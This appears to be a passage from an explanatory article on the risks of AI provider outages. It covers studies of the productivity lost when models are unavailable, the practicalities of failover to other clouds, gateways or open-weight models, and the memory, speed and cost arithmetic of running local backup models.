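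Hidden dependencies make the risk of simultaneous failures hard to judge. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that when several providers fail with no established common cause, businesses can't assess their exposure or how likely a repeat is. For example, a bank that used Claude and kept Grok as a backup might have believed in August that it had spread its risk.

Defenders of the current arrangement can point to competition. Several companies now sell frontier models, and Google reported no trouble with Gemini on 3 September. Competition also gives providers a reason to fix faults, since customers who leave during an outage may not return.

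Large providers can afford engineering that few of their customers could match. After an outage in July 2026, OpenAI promised to check that its services could survive the loss of a database copy and to improve automatic rerouting between regions. It also promised better controls on retries, the repeated requests that programs send after an error, which can overload a service as it recovers. Anthropic's use of several clouds serves a similar purpose. These measures should reduce the number of outages, though OpenAI's promises show that such protections were incomplete that summer.

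The two sides are partly measuring different things. Suppose 100 firms each run their own AI system, and each system is down 2 per cent of the time, independently of the rest. Each firm is without AI for about 175 hours a year, but more than ten firms are down at once for only about three minutes a year. If all 100 move to one provider that is down 1 per cent of the time, each firm's downtime falls to 88 hours, but all 100 are down together for those hours and none can take over another's work.

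A regulator worries about the hours when several providers are down at once, while a firm choosing a supplier mostly sees its own losses fall. Competition helps with both only if the competitors fail at different times, so it matters whether a problem at the same building took down both Claude and Grok.

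## What an outage costs and what a backup restores

Uptime figures show how long a service is down, but the cost of an outage depends on what users would have done in that time. Researchers have estimated this cost from outages and bans, which are natural experiments because users don't choose when they happen.

### Losses measured so far

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned late that month. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 programmers, comparing those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain. They used public records from the code-hosting site GitHub for the four working days before the ban and the four after.

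Overall output didn't change significantly. The daily chance that an Italian user closed an issue (a logged bug or task) fell by about a third, mostly among experienced users. Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. For two business days they were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT's faulty code may have been slowing these users down. An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a 50 per cent drop in output, but the 2024 version supersedes it.

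The ban was also easy to get around, and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, still worked. The study describes the loss of one early chatbot, so it is a poor guide to the effects of losing an agent that writes most of someone's code.

Share traders reacted more clearly. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that US trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023, which lasted about two hours on average, according to Chong in *Generative AI and the stock market*. Volume fell by roughly 10 per cent, but only after about half an hour, which suggests that traders were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than place orders. The fall was larger for companies with fresh news.

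Professional investors cut back more than private ones in that study. But WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that private investors relied on ChatGPT too, since during outages their trades stopped following AI readings of the news. A postponed or dropped trade isn't necessarily a loss, so these results measure dependence better than cost.

Evidence from the period of coding agents comes from the Ethereum blockchain, which publicly records the release of new trading programs and the trades they later make. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared those records with a register of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67 per cent of its usual level. It was 82 per cent one day later, 66 per cent two days later and 123 per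 cent three days later.

Together, those changes amount to a net shortfall of about 62 per cent of one normal day's releases, more than the eight lost hours would suggest. The estimate is imprecise, with a range that reaches almost to zero, and some of the missing releases may have come later. Programs already in use kept trading normally, because they have to act faster than a hosted language model can answer and so don't rely on one. The blockchain doesn't show which programmers used AI, so the link to coding tools is an inference, but a reasonable one because releases of non-trading programs barely changed.

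Planned experiments are getting harder to run. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, couldn't complete a follow-up to its 2025 study of programmers, partly because developers refused to work without AI.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, who agreed to give up language models for four working days. They put tasks off, accepted rougher writing and misjudged how long work would take. Some asked other people for help and found them more useful than the model. One participant would have refused to join if a coding assignment had been due that week, but users can't choose when an outage happens.

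### The same model from another cloud

The least disruptive backup is the same model from a different seller. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their clouds, so a customer can send requests there when Anthropic's own service fails. The parameters are the same, so the answers should be very similar.

The customer has to prepare before switching to a second cloud. That cloud must have approved the account for the model and granted it a large enough quota, the number of tokens it will accept per minute. Each cloud has its own sign-in method and its own name for the model, so the software needs a second set of credentials and settings. Files and unfinished batch jobs stay with the first seller.

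This backup would have helped with Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025, which barely affected customers on Google's cloud. It would not have undone the changes to Claude Code in spring 2026, which were made to the program around the model. It also does not protect against a government ordering a model's withdrawal, as happened in June 2026.

### A rival model through a gateway

Switching to another company's model protects against more kinds of failure. Companies usually do this through a gateway, a program that passes requests to any of several providers. OpenRouter, the service Karpathy compared to a transfer switch, is one example, and a company can also run its own gateway.

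When a request fails or takes too long, the gateway typically waits briefly and tries again. After several failures it sends requests to the next provider on its list, which is called failover, and tests the first one from time to time until it recovers. Failover works only if the gateway can detect the failure, so it would not have helped with Claude's bad answers in 2025. The gateway itself can also fail.

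The new model may ignore an instruction that worked with the old one, or follow it too literally. Models also use different formats to request actions, such as editing a file. A gateway can translate the format, but a model trained on one way of editing files may make more mistakes with another.

Switching in the middle of a job is harder still. Providers usually encrypt or sign a model's reasoning so that a rival's model can't use it. The replacement therefore gets a record of the first model's actions without the reasoning behind them. Claude Code had a similar problem in March 2026, when a bug deleted its earlier reasoning. The new provider also has no cached copy of the conversation, so it must process everything again at full price. If the first model sent an email just before the failure, retrying the step without checking could send it twice.

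Capacity may be the hardest part to arrange during an outage. Providers often give new customers low rate limits and raise them as spending grows. A company that normally uses 2 million tokens a minute can move only a tenth of its work to an account limited to 200,000. Sending a small share of everyday requests to the backup helps raise that limit and reveals prompts that don't work there before an emergency.

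### Open-weight models, rented or owned

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its maker can stop improving it but can't take back the copies. Many hosting companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so a customer can switch hosts and keep the same model. Renting access takes little preparation, but the customer still depends on the internet and on hosts that may use the same cloud provider. A customer who runs the model on its own hardware avoids those dependencies but is responsible for repairs.

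The best open-weight models are close to the frontier on general tests. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, they trailed closed models by 3.4 months in mid-2026, down from nearly ten months around the end of 2024.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in early 2026, and the gap in scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

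The result also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks may be a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work.

In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). A company that uses a frontier model to find flaws in its software would therefore probably lose more by switching to an open-weight model than one that uses it to summarise documents. Open-weight models can still do serious security work. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, one of them, GLM 5.3, turned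 published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

### What fits on a local machine

A local model runs on hardware that its user controls, and the first limit is memory. Models are commonly compressed to 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, which reduces accuracy somewhat. At that size, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 16 GB and one with a trillion needs 500 GB, plus the memory that holds the conversation.

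The second limit is speed. To produce one token, the chip has to read every parameter that the model uses for it. A dense model uses all of them, so for a single user:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Apple lists a memory bandwidth of 819 GB per second for its Mac Studio desktop with the M3 Ultra chip, which it has sold with up to 512 GB of memory. On that machine, the 32-billion-parameter model could produce at most 819 ÷ 16, or about 51 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A dense trillion-parameter model could produce at most about 1.6 tokens a second and would leave almost no memory free.

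Most large open-weight models avoid part of this problem with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. All the parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may use different ones. The table shows the same calculation for several models. The sizes of MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 come from Brain Drip, an online course, and the size of Kimi K3 comes from the investor Tunguz.

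| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Memory at 4 bits | Maximum speed at 819 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 32 billion | 32 billion | 16 GB | 51 tokens/s |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 10 billion | 115 GB | 164 tokens/s |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 GB | 41 tokens/s |
| Dense model | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1.6 tokens/s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | – | 1,400 GB | does not fit |

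The three-to-four-month lag applies to models near the top of this range, so most people's local backups will be further behind.

Real speeds are lower than these maximums, and long prompts add a delay. Processing a prompt takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a programming session of 100,000 tokens needs about 6.4 quadrillion operations on the 32-billion-parameter model. A machine that performs 30 trillion operations a second would take more than three and a half minutes to produce its first new word.

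Data centres can serve the same model more cheaply because many users share each read of the weights from memory. Nvidia's H100, an older data-centre chip, can read 16 GB of weights in about 5 milliseconds. In that time it can do enough arithmetic for roughly 70 tokens, so serving one user would leave most of that capacity idle. With 70 users, it produces about 70 times as much from the same read, if there is enough memory for their conversations. A data centre can also stay busy by serving customers in several time zones, while a desktop machine sits unused overnight.

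### Whether idle hardware pays

According to Anthropic, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week in it, which is 1,040 hours a year. At 99 per cent uptime, the average user would lose about ten of those hours.

The cost of an hour's outage depends on how output is measured. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that AI coding tools, including autonomous agents, raised the number of saved code changes by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. If an outage exactly reversed those gains, a programmer would lose 64 per cent of normal output measured by code changes, or 23 per cent measured by releases. For a programmer who costs $100 an hour, a year's outages would cost between $240 and $670.

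Suppose a backup machine costs $10,000, lasts four years and restores three-quarters of the loss. It costs $2,500 a year before electricity and saves one programmer between $180 and $500 a year, so five to 14 programmers would have to share it to cover its cost. If every outage fell within a 40-hour working week, the losses would be 4.2 times as large, but one programmer would still save at most about $2,100 a year.

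A pay-as-you-go account with a second provider costs almost nothing while idle, so it is the better choice for ordinary outages. A local machine makes more sense for someone who would use it daily anyway, for example on confidential documents, or who needs to work without the internet.

Local machines break too, but if their failures are independent of the provider's, both will rarely be down at once. If the machine is down 2 per cent of the time and the provider 1 per cent, they are down together for less than two hours a year. A machine that nobody has tested since the last outage is a bigger worry.

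A more serious objection is that the backup may fail at the work people pay frontier models to do. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Small differences in reliability add up over a long job. If a model completes each of 50 steps correctly 99 per cent of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it finishes the whole job 61 per cent of the time, but at 97 per cent a step that falls to 22 per cent. A weaker model could also leave errors that take longer to fix than the outage lasted.

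Waiting out an outage is often better than switching to another model. If moving a job takes half an hour each way, a two-hour outage leaves only one useful hour on the backup. The rebound Wu found on the third day suggests that programmers make up some of the delayed work. Earlier research that Wu cites found that customer-support workers who have used an AI assistant for months keep their faster pace when it fails. Waiting is a poor plan for a trader who needs to analyze fresh news, or for a company whose product depends on the model.

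### Karpathy on open models

Karpathy estimated on the podcast No Priors in March 2026 that open models were six to eight months behind closed ones, a longer lag than Epoch AI measured for the same period. He thought open models were already good enough for most consumer uses and expected many simple tasks to run locally. He also expected lasting demand for frontier models in larger projects, such as rewriting Linux in another programming language.

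Karpathy supported open models because he worried about centralized power, and he didn't present them as a remedy for outages. "Centralization has a very poor track record, in my view," he said. He wanted the whole industry to have a common platform a little behind the frontier, as it has with Linux, and he wished there were more frontier labs.

If Karpathy is right about which work will stay with closed models, open models will protect some people more than others in an intelligence brownout. Someone who asks a chatbot how to boil an egg can switch to a small local model and hardly notice. Programmers and researchers who rely on closed models for their hardest work will have much more trouble finding a substitute.
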